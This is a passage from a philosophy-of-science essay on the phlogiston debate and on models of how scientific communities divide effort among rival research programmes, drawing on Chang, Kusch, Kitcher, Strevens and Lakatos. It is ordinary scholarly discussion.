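Chang replies that Cavendish's theory of 1784 had none of these inconsistencies, and that Philip Kitcher and others who rely on Kirwan's failure have not dealt with Cavendish's version. The reply is fair, since a theory should be compared with its rival in its best version. But Cavendish's version mainly shows that phlogiston could account for the experiments on water as well as Lavoisier's theory did. Chemists who did not already prefer phlogiston had little reason to do so because of it.

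Jacoby argues in *The Chemical Revolution and Perspectivism* that chemists had good, objective reasons to prefer oxygen, because both sides already trusted the balance and Lavoisier's use of evidence fitted their shared standards better. He draws on Kirwan's and Priestley's responses to the gun-barrel experiment. The argument is strong against those two but weaker against Cavendish, whose theory is compatible with the measured weights.

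### How many chemists resisted?

Chang supports the historical claim with a list of 24 people who did not simply convert to Lavoisier's system. He classes eleven as die-hards, such as Priestley and James Watt, eight as fence-sitters, such as Cavendish, and five as younger critics, such as Davy, most of whom wanted to replace Lavoisier's theory without going back to phlogiston. He also quotes a letter from 1800 in which Joseph Banks, president of the Royal Society, told the astronomer William Herschel that the French system "already totters on its base".

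Kusch objects that Chang's list of names doesn't show how widespread dissent was without a total for comparison. Perrin counted French authors and found that 45 had accepted the main points of Lavoisier's system by 1789 and another 24 supported it publicly during the 1790s. Only six of the 75, or 8 per cent, went on resisting after 1789. Three people on Chang's list had died by 1786. Chang counts Berthollet as a fence-sitter because he disagreed with Lavoisier about acids, but Berthollet published several attacks on phlogiston. Johan Gadolin, another fence-sitter on the list, published the first Lavoisian textbook in Swedish in 1798.

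These numbers are hard to reconcile with a slow transition in France. The debate came later elsewhere, and Chang's list still shows that able people had doubts well after 1789. But someone could doubt Lavoisier's theories of heat and acids without thinking that phlogiston should survive. Kusch complains that Chang treats every argument against Lavoisier as an argument for phlogiston.

### Priestley's persistence

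Priestley, the most famous holdout in the history of chemistry, was Kuhn's example of resistance that is unreasonable but not illogical. Kuhn added that a person who keeps resisting after the whole profession has converted has "ceased to be a scientist".

Priestley's record is more complicated than his reputation, because he kept responding to evidence while remaining attached to phlogiston. In 1784 he stopped identifying inflammable air with phlogiston and adopted Cavendish's theory. According to Kusch, he accepted the oxygen theory of acids from 1788 and the oxidation of metals from 1796. The oxygen theory of acids was a part of Lavoisier's system that turned out to be false. In 1796 Priestley published a defence of phlogiston from exile in America, and in 1802 he was reporting experiments with Alessandro Volta's new battery.

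Priestley's work also helped Lavoisier, who relied on the gas that Priestley had collected from mercury calx and whose reading of the lead experiment was confirmed by the water Priestley found. Both contributions came before most chemists had abandoned phlogiston. They show that Lavoisier benefited from a skilled rival in the 1770s and 1780s, but not that Priestley's persistence after 1790 was equally useful. The historian Frederic Holmes, whom Kusch cites, found that Priestley had come to agree that weight should decide questions of composition but never managed to get stable measurements.

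### Kusch on trust

Most of Kusch's objections are about the history, but in the one he considers most important, he grants for the sake of argument that the experiments were not decisive. He argues that chemists still had overwhelmingly good reasons to side with Lavoisier, because they also had evidence about whom to trust. Nobody can repeat every experiment, so scientists rely on one another's track record, training and professional standing.

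Trust matters most in what the sociologist Harry Collins calls the experimenters' regress. Two groups cannot agree on a theory because they disagree about who did the experiment properly, and they cannot settle that because each judges the experiment by whether it gave the result its own theory predicts.

Kusch's main example is a dispute that the historian Karl Hufbauer described in 1982. Around 1790 several German phlogistonists claimed that freshly made mercury calx gives off no oxygen when heated, and that Lavoisier had used old calx that had absorbed water from the air. Chemists in Berlin repeated the experiment many times and found oxygen each time. By 1792 the phlogistonists accepted this but said the oxygen came from the absorbed water. They proposed a two-stage test: first drive out all the water, then heat the dry calx. If any oxygen appeared in the second stage, they could say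 the first had not been done properly.

In 1793 Sigismund Friedrich Hermbstädt ended the deadlock. He used both his own calx and calx his opponents had sent him, and sent them samples of his to check. He worked in front of more than a dozen witnesses, including his opponents' students, and published the results in a widely read journal. In each case the weight of the oxygen equalled the weight the calx had lost. The phlogistonists' resistance collapsed within months.

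Kusch reads this as a social process in which a community worked out whom to trust. Trust was at stake, and Hermbstädt was a good publicist, but testing an opponent's own sample is also a sensible control because it removes the suspicion that the experimenter chose a bad one. Kusch would not object, since he denies that social reasons and good reasons are opposed. He thinks the two were so closely mixed that Chang cannot isolate a purely experimental case for phlogiston and base a policy on it.

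The argument is stronger against the claim that chemists had no good reason to accept Lavoisier's system than against pluralism. A chemist in 1795 who trusted Hermbstädt had good reason to believe that mercury calx contains oxygen, and so to accept Lavoisier's account of the calx. But that was not a reason for every chemist to stop pursuing phlogiston.

### Were there two systems?

Chang explains Lavoisier's success partly by a longer trend he calls compositionism. Chemists increasingly thought of substances as combinations of stable building blocks, and kept track of them by weight. In his view, phlogiston belonged to an older tradition in which a few special principles give other substances their properties.

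In *A Revolution that never happened*, Klein (2014) denies that there were two traditions. In 1718 Étienne-François Geoffroy published a table showing how strongly various substances combine with one another, and he listed phlogiston in the same way as acids and metals. The Swedish chemist Torbern Bergman, a phlogistonist, calculated how much phlogiston different metals contain. Phlogistonists introduced quantitative chemical analysis, and Lavoisier later refined it. Lavoisier mostly reversed the existing classification, so that metals became simple substances and their calxes became compounds. By Klein's count, he also added 27 hypothetical simple substances, compared with two in the phlogiston system, so it is hard to call his chemistry more empirical.

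Kusch also points to the variety among phlogistonists. Stahl, the French chemists and the British students of gases had different aims and methods, and Cavendish and Kirwan disagreed about what inflammable air was. *The Reality of Phlogiston in Great Britain* (Stewart, 2012) continues the argument of *The 'Instrumental' Reality of Phlogiston* (Kim, 2008) that phlogiston was not the central theory of eighteenth-century chemistry that historians had supposed. Chang requires a system to be coherent, and Kusch therefore doubts that the phlogistonists ever had one.

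Chang replies to the charge of disunity that one phlogistonist's position does not become irrational because another contradicts it, and that Lavoisier's allies also disagreed among themselves. This defends the individual chemists, but it is less help to a community that wants to keep the phlogiston system going, because someone has to decide which versions to support. Klein suggests that the same variety made phlogiston hard to teach. Martin Heinrich Klaproth, Germany's leading chemist, could not decide between the theories in 1792, but by 1807 he was using Lavoisier's system in his lectures.

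Chang replied to Klein and Kusch in a 2015 paper, "The Chemical Revolution Revisited". He agreed with Klein that Lavoisier did not drastically change what chemists thought the world was made of, but maintained that the two sides in the Chemical Revolution differed in their methods and in how they judged success. Against Kusch, he argued that Lavoisier's victory was slow and incomplete. He accepted that rhetoric and social factors contributed to it, but still gave compositionism a significant role.

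If Klein is right, pluralism about phlogiston would have required much less of chemists than Chang's terms suggest. They could have kept phlogiston as a second hypothesis within the same practice, without maintaining a separate system with its own training and methods. Cavendish did roughly this when he explained his results both with and without phlogiston.

### What chemistry might have gained

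The counterfactual claim concerns two subjects that Lavoisier's theory handled badly, the first of which is chemical energy. When charcoal burns, it loses chemical energy, which a phlogistonist would have described as losing phlogiston. Chang thinks that chemists who tracked phlogiston were tracking something like potential energy, which chemists who tracked only weights lost sight of. The chemist William Odling had suggested this in 1871.

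The other subject is electricity. Chemists now explain the shine and pliability of metals by electrons that move freely through them, and a metal gives up electrons when it rusts. Phlogistonists thought that metals share a substance that they lose when they rust. The American chemist Gilbert Newton Lewis made a similar comparison in 1926. Chang adds that phlogiston might have helped chemists discover the photoelectric effect, cathode rays and radioactivity earlier in the nineteenth century.

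Johann Wilhelm Ritter's work gives the idea some historical support. When William Nicholson and Anthony Carlisle split water with an electric current in 1800, they were surprised that hydrogen appeared at one wire and oxygen at the other, almost two inches away. This was hard to explain if the current was breaking up water. Ritter answered that water is an element, which forms hydrogen when it combines with negative electricity and oxygen when it combines with positive electricity. Replacing negative electricity with phlogiston gives a theory very close to Cavendish's. The distance remained unexplained until the 1880s, when Svante Arrhenius attributed it to electrically charged particles in the solution.

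Kusch gives several reasons to doubt the counterfactual claim. More than two dozen eighteenth-century authors connected phlogiston with electricity, but they disagreed about the nature of both, and most of their ideas conflicted with those of Cavendish, Kirwan and Priestley. Martinus van Marum, the leading expert on the connection, decided in 1785 that Lavoisier's system suited his electrical research better. Odling and Lewis wrote only briefly and ignored the variety of phlogiston theories. To show that phlogiston would have led to electrons sooner, Chang needs to identify a particular version of the theory that chemists could realistically have developed.

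Hricko (2017), in *Scientific Rationality*, adds that several prominent phlogistonists identified phlogiston with hydrogen, and that this view was fairly well entrenched by the early nineteenth century. Chemists who kept phlogiston would then probably have continued to think of it as a gas with weight, and might have kept looking for hydrogen in metals. Hricko therefore considers the benefits Chang describes unlikely.

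Ritter is Chang's best answer, because he developed a similar idea in the right direction and at the right time. But his view did not lead to the electron or to a theory of chemical energy. This is weak evidence against the counterfactual claim, since Ritter had few supporters and Chang thinks more would have made a difference. The evidence so far supports treating the claim only as an interesting conjecture, but *Lost in innovation the case of phlogiston*, an online essay that draws on Chang's book, states as fact that Lavoisier's followers delayed the understanding of energy and electrons "by decades".

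### From one case to a norm

Hricko concludes that it was rational for chemists to eliminate phlogiston and that it would also have been rational to keep it. On his view, rationality sometimes permits more than one choice and requires none of them. This fits the evidence well, since Kirwan had good reasons to abandon phlogiston and Cavendish had good reasons in 1784 to keep it. Hricko's view also supports part of what Chang wants, because colleagues who accept it have no grounds for calling a careful holdout irrational.

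Under active normative pluralism, a community should keep an alternative going, not just permit it. This takes researchers' time away from other work. A chemist who spent the 1790s improving phlogiston theory was not analysing minerals or studying gases with Lavoisier's methods. To justify the policy, Chang would have to compare what chemistry might have gained from phlogiston with what those chemists would otherwise have done, and he cannot make that comparison from a single case.

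The phlogiston case was less useful as a guide at the time than it looks in hindsight. Gordin points out that Chang judges past science partly by present knowledge, though openly and on behalf of the losers. We can see that phlogiston resembled electrons and potential energy in some respects because we know about both. A community in 1790 that wanted to keep the valuable parts of the old chemistry could not have told these resemblances from the errors, such as the idea that water is an element.

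The online essay recommends a more modest policy: supporters of the winning theory should incorporate the insights of the losing one. Some chemists did this at the time. The historian Douglas Allchin found that many of them used oxygen to explain weights while keeping phlogiston for what we would now call energy. They got some of the benefits of toleration without maintaining a separate phlogiston system, although they still had to decide which of the old questions were worth keeping.

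## Kitcher and Strevens on dividing scientists among rival programmes

Feyerabend left open how many scientists should work on rival theories, and Chang recommended keeping alternatives going but did not weigh the benefit against the researchers' time it would take. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, offered a way to calculate both the number of scientists and this trade-off. He asked whether a community of scientists who each reason well could still be badly run.

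Kitcher imagines that just before noon on 23 April 1787, the phlogiston theory has a probability of 0.51 and Lavoisier's theory 0.49. At noon Lavoisier does an experiment that reverses the two figures. If every chemist is rational and the news travels fast, they all change sides at nearly the same moment. But someone in charge of chemistry as a field would want a few chemists to be slower to switch, because the evidence is so close to even.

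One could reply that all the chemists can accept the better theory while only some pursue it, but Kitcher thinks this is not enough by itself. People who want true beliefs and ignore what everyone else is doing also have reason to work on the better-supported theory, since work on a false theory tends to produce more falsehoods. Working on the weaker theory looks reasonable only for someone who belongs to a group and takes the others' choices into account.

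### Individual choices and the community optimum

Kitcher works out most of the details for a choice between methods, which is mathematically simpler than a choice between theories. In his example, some chemists want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or guess and build models, and everybody agrees that crystallography gives each chemist a better chance. Every chemist therefore chooses crystallography, and they never find the structure if only model-building can reveal it.

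Kitcher calls the division that results from such choices the individually rational distribution. The community optimum is the division that gives the group its best chance of success. He tries several versions of individual rationality, and the two distributions can differ under all of them. A chemist might compare the methods' ultimate prospects, what one person could achieve alone with each, or each method's chance of success after he joined it. The last rule makes crowding worse, because a method that already has many workers usually has the higher chance.

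A philosopher could close the gap between individual and collective rationality by defining people as rational only if they choose what is best for the group. Kitcher regards this as an altruistic ideal, rather different from what philosophers have traditionally meant by rationality.

### How many people the weaker method should have

Let N be the number of scientists and n the number who use the better method. Each method has a ceiling, p₁ for the better one and p₂ for the weaker one, which is its chance of success with unlimited workers. In Kitcher's first model, n workers give the better method a chance of

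p₁(1 − e^(−kn)),

where e is about 2.718 and k measures how quickly a method responds to extra workers. The first few workers add the most, and each later one adds less. Kitcher also assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed, so the community's chance of success is the sum

p₁(1 − e^(−kn)) + p₂(1 − e^(−k(N − n))).

Moving one more person to the better method adds roughly kp₁e^(−kn) to this sum and takes away roughly kp₂e^(−k(N − n)). At the optimum the gain equals the loss:

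p₁e^(−kn) = p₂e^(−k(N − n)).

Dividing and taking natural logarithms gives

ln p₁ − ln p₂ = k(2n − N), so n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k.

The community should divide only if this n is smaller than N, that is, if ln(p₁/p₂) < kN. Division is therefore worthwhile when there are many scientists, when methods respond quickly to effort, or when the two ceilings are close together.

Suppose p₁ = 0.6, p₂ = 0.3 and k = 0.1, so that ten workers give a method about 63 per cent of its maximum chance of success. With 50 scientists, the formula gives n = 28.5. If 28 or 29 of them work on the better method and the rest on the weaker one, the community's chance of success is about 0.83, compared with about 0.60 if all 50 work on the better method. The last twenty or so would add almost nothing to the better method because it is already close to its maximum, so they would be far more useful on the weaker one.

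If a community with the same two methods has six scientists or fewer, all of them should use the better method, because each of them is still more useful there. The formula's threshold is just under seven, but since scientists cannot be split, moving one to the weaker method first becomes worthwhile when there are eight.

The condition for dividing scientists between methods is quite easy to meet, but dividing them may bring little benefit. Even if the weaker method's chance of success could never exceed 0.01, a community of 50 should still put four or five people on it. This would raise the community's chance of success by only about 0.1 percentage points, and those people might well do more good in another field. Kitcher treats the number of scientists as fixed and acknowledges that this is unrealistic.

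The large gain in the main example also depends on assuming that only one method can succeed. If the methods instead succeed or fail independently, some of the weaker method's successes will duplicate the better one's. The best division then puts 31 of the 50 scientists on the better method and gives about a 0.68 chance of success. Dividing the scientists raises that chance by 9 percentage points, instead of 23.

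### Methods that need a critical mass

Kitcher doubted that early workers always add the most. Progress may be slow until enough people have joined, then fast, then slow again as the method runs out of useful work. If s is the number of workers at which a method reaches its ceiling p, his S-shaped curve is

p(n) = p(3(n/s)² − 2(n/s)³) for n below s, and p(n) = p from then on.

If the community has at least twice as many scientists as one method can use, it can saturate both methods. If it has between one and two times as many, it should still divide, because scientists beyond the better method's saturation point would add nothing to it. If it has no more scientists than one method can use, everyone should join the better one.

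The table shows the chance that a community of 50 succeeds, with ceilings of 0.6 and 0.3 as before. In the last column, each method reaches its ceiling at 20 workers.

| Workers on the weaker method | Early workers add most | S-shaped returns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.6% | 60.0% |
| 1 | 62.4% | 60.2% |
| 5 | 71.1% | 64.7% |
| 10 | 77.9% | 75.0% |
| 20 | 83.0% | 90.0% |

On the first curve, a single holdout on the weaker method gives it a 2.9 per cent chance of success, and losing one worker out of fifty barely lowers the better method's chance. Each later recruit to the weaker method adds less than the first. On the S-shaped curve, a single holdout adds only about 0.2 percentage points, but a group of twenty adds 30 percentage points. A community with S-shaped returns needs holdouts even more than the other community does, but it needs a sizeable group of them.

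The value of a lone holdout therefore depends heavily on the kind of work. Someone who needs only pencil and paper to develop a neglected mathematical idea may be on the first curve. Someone trying to continue a method that requires large instruments or several specialists is more likely to be at the bottom of the second. Such a person might still help by preserving skills until others join, but Kitcher's model leaves out this benefit because it compares divisions of labour at a single time.

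### Choosing between theories

Theories are harder to model, because a community can be wrong about which theory is true as well as about which will solve its problems. Kitcher takes two incompatible theories with probabilities q₁ and q₂ that add up to 1, where q₁ is slightly larger. If everyone works on the first theory, the community gains a value of u₁ if it is true and loses the same amount if it is false, so the expected value is

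q₁u₁ − q₂u₁ = (q₁ − q₂)u₁.

If the community divides, it can settle the question when one theory overcomes its anomalies and the other, after a fair trial, does not. Settling it this way is worth u₂, which is less than u₁ because some of the effort went into a false theory. Let p be the chance that a true theory overcomes its anomalies when enough people work on it. If there are enough scientists to give both theories a fair trial, dividing is better when

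pu₂ > (q₁ − q₂)u₁.

With probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, the right-hand side is only 0.1u₁, so if p is one half, dividing is better as long as u₂ is more than a fifth of u₁. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.8u₁, and dividing is better only if a true theory is very likely to solve its problems and the wasted effort does little harm.

This is a weaker defence of tenacity than Kitcher's examples suggest. He was glad that Alexander du Toit went on defending continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have shown it was impossible. If their arguments had really made drift very improbable, the inequality implies that abandoning it would usually have been better. Kitcher also assumed that only a true theory can overcome all its anomalies. He called this assumption very optimistic. It makes dividing scientists look better than it is, because an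 ingenious group can keep a false theory looking plausible.

### Prizes and impure motives

No philosopher-monarch assigns scientists to methods, so Kitcher asked whether selfish motives could lead them to spread out across methods. Suppose that whoever finds the structure of the molecule wins a prize, and that everybody using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. A method with a high chance of success is attractive, but each chemist who joins it reduces the others' chances of winning. Some chemists will therefore prefer a less promising method that fewer people use.

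The numbers settle when nobody can improve their chance by switching. Kitcher shows that for the first curve this happens near

n = p₁N/(p₁ + p₂),

provided that even the weaker method ends up close to its ceiling. In the example with 50 scientists the formula gives 33, but the weaker method is still well short of its ceiling, so the approximation is rough. Comparing the tickets directly, the numbers settle at 36 on the better method and 14 on the weaker one. The chance of success is then 0.81, a little below the optimum of 0.83 and far above the 0.60 of the high-minded chemists.

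Scientists seeking the prize still overcrowd the better method, because each newcomer gets an equal share of its chance of success even if they add little to it. The thirty-sixth worker raises that chance by less than 0.2 percentage points but gets a 1.6 per cent chance of winning the prize.

With S-shaped returns, the prize may fail to divide the community between the two methods. When all 50 scientists use the better method, each has a 1.2 per cent chance of winning. Anyone who switched to the weaker method alone would have a 0.2 per cent chance, so nobody switches. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole group. If ten people switched together, each would have a 1.5 per cent chance. None of them would then gain by going back, and others would follow until about 15 people were using the weaker method. Kitcher concluded that some local autocracy can make a community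 more flexible.

He mentioned other motives that might have a similar effect, including perseverance, personal investment in an idea and national loyalty. These explain holdouts better than the prize does, because prize-seekers stay on the weaker method only while it gives them a better chance of winning, whereas stubborn people may stay after that. But nothing in the model makes the number of stubborn people match the number the community needs.

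### Strevens on the priority rule

Scientists' main reward is credit for being first. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, argued that this reward system is especially well suited to dividing scientists efficiently among research programmes. Rubin and Schneider, in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, quote the two parts of his priority rule: scientists get rewards only for what they achieve, not for talent or hard work, and only the first discovery of something counts as an achievement.

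Strevens defends the priority rule on the grounds that it gives scientists roughly the right reasons to choose one programme over another, though it can look unfair and wasteful because a team that finishes a week late gets nothing for years of good work. In *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) describe his comparison of the rule with a scheme he called Marge, which rewards scientists according to how much they add to their own programme's chance of success. Marge avoids the overcrowding in Kitcher's lottery because newcomers who add little receive little reward. The priority rule encourages more scientists to join the programme with the higher maximum chance of success than Marge does, and Strevens considered this closer to the optimum.

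The earlier example, in the version where both methods can succeed independently, shows why. Under Marge, 28 scientists choose the better method, while the optimum is 31. The shortfall arises because Marge rewards a programme's workers in full even when the other programme has already made the discovery. Under the priority rule, the second programme to succeed gets no reward. This lowers the expected reward more for scientists on the weaker method, since their rival is more likely to succeed. If each programme is equally likely to finish first when both succeed, about 29 scientists choose the better method. This improves the community's chance of success only slightly, since that chance is about 0.68 in all three cases. Most of the benefit comes from dividing the scientists at all, which both schemes do.

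In practice, credit is divided less unequally than under Strevens's rule. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used the Protein Data Bank to identify races in structural biology, a field much like the one in Kitcher's story of the molecule. Teams that lost were less likely to publish in top journals and received 21 per cent fewer citations. This penalty is substantial, but the second team still gets most of the citations. Scientists in that field therefore have less reason to avoid a crowded race than they would under the strict rule.

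In *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), Strevens later examined how the priority rule might fail to direct scientists to the right problems. *The credit incentive to be a maverick* argues that, even in theory, using credit to produce a desirable mixture of risk-takers and followers is less straightforward than it seems.

### What scientists know about one another

Prize-seekers can divide themselves well only if they know how many people are using each method and how each method responds to extra workers. Kitcher thought assuming this knowledge was an acceptable idealization. Scientists have a rough sense of when a method is overcrowded or needs a critical mass, and he replaced that sense with exact numbers.

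Muldoon and Weisberg tested what happens when scientists' knowledge is incomplete. They simulated 500 scientists choosing between two projects with equal rewards and equal ceilings, one of which needed more workers to reach its ceiling. They placed the scientists at random on a 35-by-35-unit surface, where distance represented how easily people communicate. Each scientist counted the colleagues within a certain radius, calculated the reward under Marge for joining each project, and chose the higher one. When every scientist could see all the others, the simulation reproduced Strevens's pattern, and with so many scientists, most chose the harder project.

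As the radius shrank, scientists moved to the easier project. Most worked on it at a radius of 12 units or less, and below 7 units nobody worked on the harder one. A radius of 7 covers about an eighth of the surface, so these scientists could see roughly 60 colleagues. Their mistake was to treat those 60 as the whole field. In a small community everyone should take the easier project, just as everyone should take the better method in Kitcher's community of six. A large field whose members each see only a small part of it can therefore behave like a collection of small fields that all make the same choice.

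One possible remedy is for scientists to treat the colleagues they can see as a sample of the field. Muldoon and Weisberg doubt this would work, because scientists mostly talk to others who work on similar things. They would also need to know the total size of the field to turn proportions into numbers of scientists, and membership lists and conference attendance are poor guides to its size.

The other kind of ignorance did less damage. Muldoon and Weisberg gave the scientists different beliefs about how easy each project was, keeping the average belief correct. The share of scientists on the wrong project rose from 1 per cent to 7 per cent as the beliefs became more varied, and to nearly 12 per cent when the projects differed more in difficulty. With 500 scientists, too many were always on the easier project, but with 50, about 17 per cent were on the harder project when they should have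 been on the easier one. When the simulation combined varied beliefs with a very small radius, the two errors partly cancelled out.

Muldoon and Weisberg conclude that the priority rule could make matters worse in real communities, because it pushes more scientists towards the project that already has too many. They support this conclusion by argument, since the simulations they report used Marge rather than the priority rule. They also accept that a small, close-knit field, such as the one that found the structure of DNA, may come close to meeting Kitcher's conditions.

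They agree with Kitcher that communities are often right to hedge their bets, and that self-interest can sometimes help. Their objection doesn't affect his optimum, but it undermines confidence that credit will produce the right division without anyone arranging it. If it doesn't, the neglected programme has too few people, and a researcher who stays with it out of conviction may be worth more to the community than in Kitcher's model, where scientists are well informed.

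### Unequal credit and new programmes

Rubin and Schneider question a different assumption, that credit reliably goes to whoever was first. In their model, news of a discovery spreads from person to person, and people credit whoever they hear of first. When two scientists made the same discovery, the better-connected one usually got the credit. When one belonged to a group that had been in the field longer and the other to a newer group, the member of the older group got the credit 42 per cent of the time and the member of the newer group 17 per cent, although neither group was more skilled.

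Rubin and Schneider then let scientists choose between two programmes partly by how often people like themselves had recently received credit in each. The community began at its optimum, with 70 people in one programme and 30 in the other, and soon moved away from it. They measured this movement by the number of people, which makes its effect on the chance of a discovery look larger than it is. With their return functions, that chance is about 92.2 per cent at the optimum, 91.7 per cent with twenty people in the wrong programme, and 90.9 per cent with everyone in the better one. The unfairness in their model is a bigger problem than the loss of efficiency.

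All these models take the rival programmes as given. *A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2014) objects that the people who develop existing theories must also create the new ones. In its model, a theory becomes more rewarding as more people currently use it, because they can specialize, and less rewarding as the total work already done on it grows. Scientists can also start a new theory, and are more likely to do so when the existing ones offer little. The simulated community repeatedly gathers around one theory and later leaves it for others.

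Kitcher's formula therefore helps with tenacity more than with proliferation. A community that can estimate the prospects of an existing, weaker programme can use the formula to decide how many people should stay with it. Feyerabend also wanted scientists to invent theories that nobody had thought of yet, and a community has no values of p or k for those.

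## Whether a failing programme can be recognised in time

To use Kitcher's formula, a community has to estimate each programme's chance of success, and the main evidence for an existing programme is its record so far. Lakatos's tests of progress are a way to assess that record. But Lakatos also allowed scientists to stay with a degenerating programme, because it might recover. Feyerabend replied, in his essay for Lakatos and Musgrave's 1970 volume, that the tests have no practical force without a time limit, and that a time limit would bring back the problem Lakatos had set out to solve.

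### The time-limit objection

Feyerabend's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A programme that looks degenerating today may be at the start of a long advance.
2. Scientists therefore should not have to abandon a programme as soon as it begins to degenerate.
3. Without a time limit for recovery, scientists never know when to apply Lakatos's standards.
4. Any time limit is arbitrary, because the reason for waiting that long is also a reason for waiting longer.
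5. Lakatos's standards are therefore either empty or open to his own objection to naive falsificationism, that it rejects theories before they have had time to improve.

Programmes sometimes recover. The environmental programme in IQ research recovered thirteen years after Urbach and Lakatos judged it degenerating, and Prout's idea took far longer. These cases do not show how often recovery happens. In *For and Against Method*, Motterlini wrote an imaginary dialogue between Lakatos and Feyerabend that paraphrases their published arguments and those of some of their colleagues. In the dialogue, Lakatos claims that nobody in the history of physics has rescued a highly degenerating programme when a progressive alternative was available. The kinetic theory of heat counts against this claim, since on Lakatos's own account it lagged behind its rival for decades before 1905. One could reply that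 it was never highly degenerating, but then the claim depends on what counts as highly degenerating.

Feyerabend's third step is less convincing, because people can use a standard that has no deadline. A department that sees a programme's record getting worse can appoint fewer people to it each year without ever declaring that it has failed. Kuhn similarly complained that Lakatos must give criteria scientists can use at the time, or he has told them nothing. Lakatos answered that he had given such criteria, and he was right. A chemist in 1890 could have counted the novel facts that Prout's supporters had predicted, though he could not have known from the count whether the programme would recover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Lakatos gave no way to measure how degenerate a programme is, and no point at which degeneration becomes fatal.

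Lakatos's comparison of rivals indirectly limits how long scientists can reasonably stay with a failing programme. When one programme keeps predicting new facts, those facts are anomalies for its rival. If the rival's members can explain them only afterwards, by ad hoc changes, their programme is degenerating by definition. Scientists then have a reason to leave it that does not depend on a fixed deadline. This comparison makes Feyerabend's question easier, but he can still ask how far behind a programme must fall, and for how long, before scientists should leave it.

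The fourth step depends on Feyerabend's question, "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" One answer is that each year without a recovery is evidence that none is coming. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 30 per cent of programmes in this condition are able to recover, and that each of those has a 20 per cent chance of doing so in any given year. After n years without a recovery, the probability that a programme is one of those able to recover is

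0.3 × 0.8ⁿ / (0.3 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.7).

This falls from 30 per cent at the start to about 12 per cent after five years and 4 per cent after ten. The chance of a recovery in the following year is a fifth of that, or 6, 2.5 and 0.9 per cent. If a recovery would be worth forty years of the group's work on something else, the group should continue while next year's chance is above one in forty, which means stopping after five years. If a recovery would be worth a hundred years of other work, the group should stop after ten.

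A time limit need not be arbitrary, but the right limit depends on numbers that nobody can measure well for a single programme. Feyerabend's objection is much stronger in this form. The limit would also have to vary from case to case, which is a problem for anyone who wants one rule for all of science.

The comparison with naive falsificationism is a little unfair to Lakatos. A scientist who rejected theories at the first conflict with an observation would end up with none. A ten-year limit would lead to far fewer mistakes, because it would end some programmes too early but leave others alone.

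### Lakatos's replies

Motterlini (2001) notes in *Reconstructing Lakatos* that Lakatos, in his 1963–64 essays on mathematics, thought a theory has a natural saturation point, after which people should reject it. By 1970 Lakatos used the phrase only ironically, because he thought nobody can predict where human imagination will stop finding new theories with more content.

Lakatos answered Feyerabend and Kuhn in a note to a 1971 paper, reprinted in *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*. He thought their objections were irrelevant because they confused appraising a programme with advising scientists what to do. In his view, a scientist may rationally stay with a degenerating programme until a rival overtakes it, and even afterwards. "What one must not do is to deny its poor public record," he wrote. Taking that risk is rational as long as one does not deceive oneself about it. Elsewhere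 in the paper he asked for the scores of the rival sides to be publicly displayed at all times.

Musgrave compared this position to a cookbook whose author gives a recipe for pizza and then says readers may do whatever they like as long as they record it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same complaint, comparing the position to a police force that can call people criminals but never arrest them. Lakatos had also defined rejecting a programme as deciding to stop working on it, and had given rules for eliminating programmes, so it is hard to believe he never meant to advise anyone.

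An appraisal can still be useful to scientists who are free to ignore it. But Lakatos's appraisals are about a programme's past, so they help a scientist choose what to work on only if programmes that have progressed recently are more likely to progress in the next few years.

Lakatos saw part of this problem. He accepted that his methodology needs a conjectural principle connecting success by its standards with nearness to the truth, and he urged Popper to admit a "whiff" of inductivism for the same reason. Someone deciding which programme to work on needs a more specific assumption about how long progress and degeneration tend to last. Historians could check this assumption, unlike Lakatos's principle.

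The requirement that scientists admit their programme's record is more substantial than Feyerabend allowed. He compared it to letting a thief steal as much as he likes and praising him as honest because he admits it. The comparison fails in one important respect, because theft harms the victim whether or not the thief confesses. A scientist who stays with a failing programme can do harm mainly by misleading other people, such as students choosing a subject or a foundation deciding on a grant. If the scientist tells them that the programme has predicted nothing new for years, they can make their own decisions. Feyerabend was right, however, that honesty differs from rationality, since a scientist can describe a programme's record accurately and still be foolish to stay with it.

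### Journals and research foundations

In the same note, Lakatos added that people who stick to a degenerating programme have less freedom than this suggests, because they can mostly do so only in private. He thought scientific journal editors should refuse their papers, which would usually contain either solemn restatements of their position or ad hoc adjustments to absorb the counter-evidence. "Research foundations, too, should refuse money," he wrote.

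According to Motterlini, Feyerabend took these remarks to show that Lakatos had no argument that scientists must leave a degenerating programme, and so tried to create conditions under which they could hardly stay. Feyerabend concluded that the standards alone could not rule out even the most outrageous behaviour, and that they influenced scientists only when institutions applied them conservatively.

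The remark about journals can reasonably be read as advice to judge individual papers. An editor can reject a paper because it contains nothing new, whatever programme its author belongs to. If a member of a degenerating programme submits a paper with a new and testable prediction, the editor should consider it like any other, so the programme can still recover in the journals. An editor who refused all work on the programme would also exclude work by its critics. Newton, for example, developed the Cartesian theory that a whirling fluid carries the planets round the Sun, in order to show that it conflicts with Kepler's laws.

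Funding is harder to defend in this way, because a foundation has to decide before anyone does the work. If every foundation refuses, the programme's members cannot run the experiment that might have revived it, and its failure to recover will seem to confirm the appraisal. A theorist may get by with a salary and a library, but an experimental group will have to close. For such a group, Lakatos's remarks do restore the command, and without the time limit Feyerabend had asked for, since foundations refuse money as soon as they judge the programme to be degenerating.

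Lakatos also gave a reason to distrust the records that foundations would use. He thought that a brilliant school of scholars, with a rich society paying for a few well-planned tests, might succeed in pushing any programme ahead, however fantastic. If that is even partly true, a programme may look progressive because it has had more money and talent than its rival. A foundation that funds only progressive programmes would then reinforce its own earlier funding decisions.

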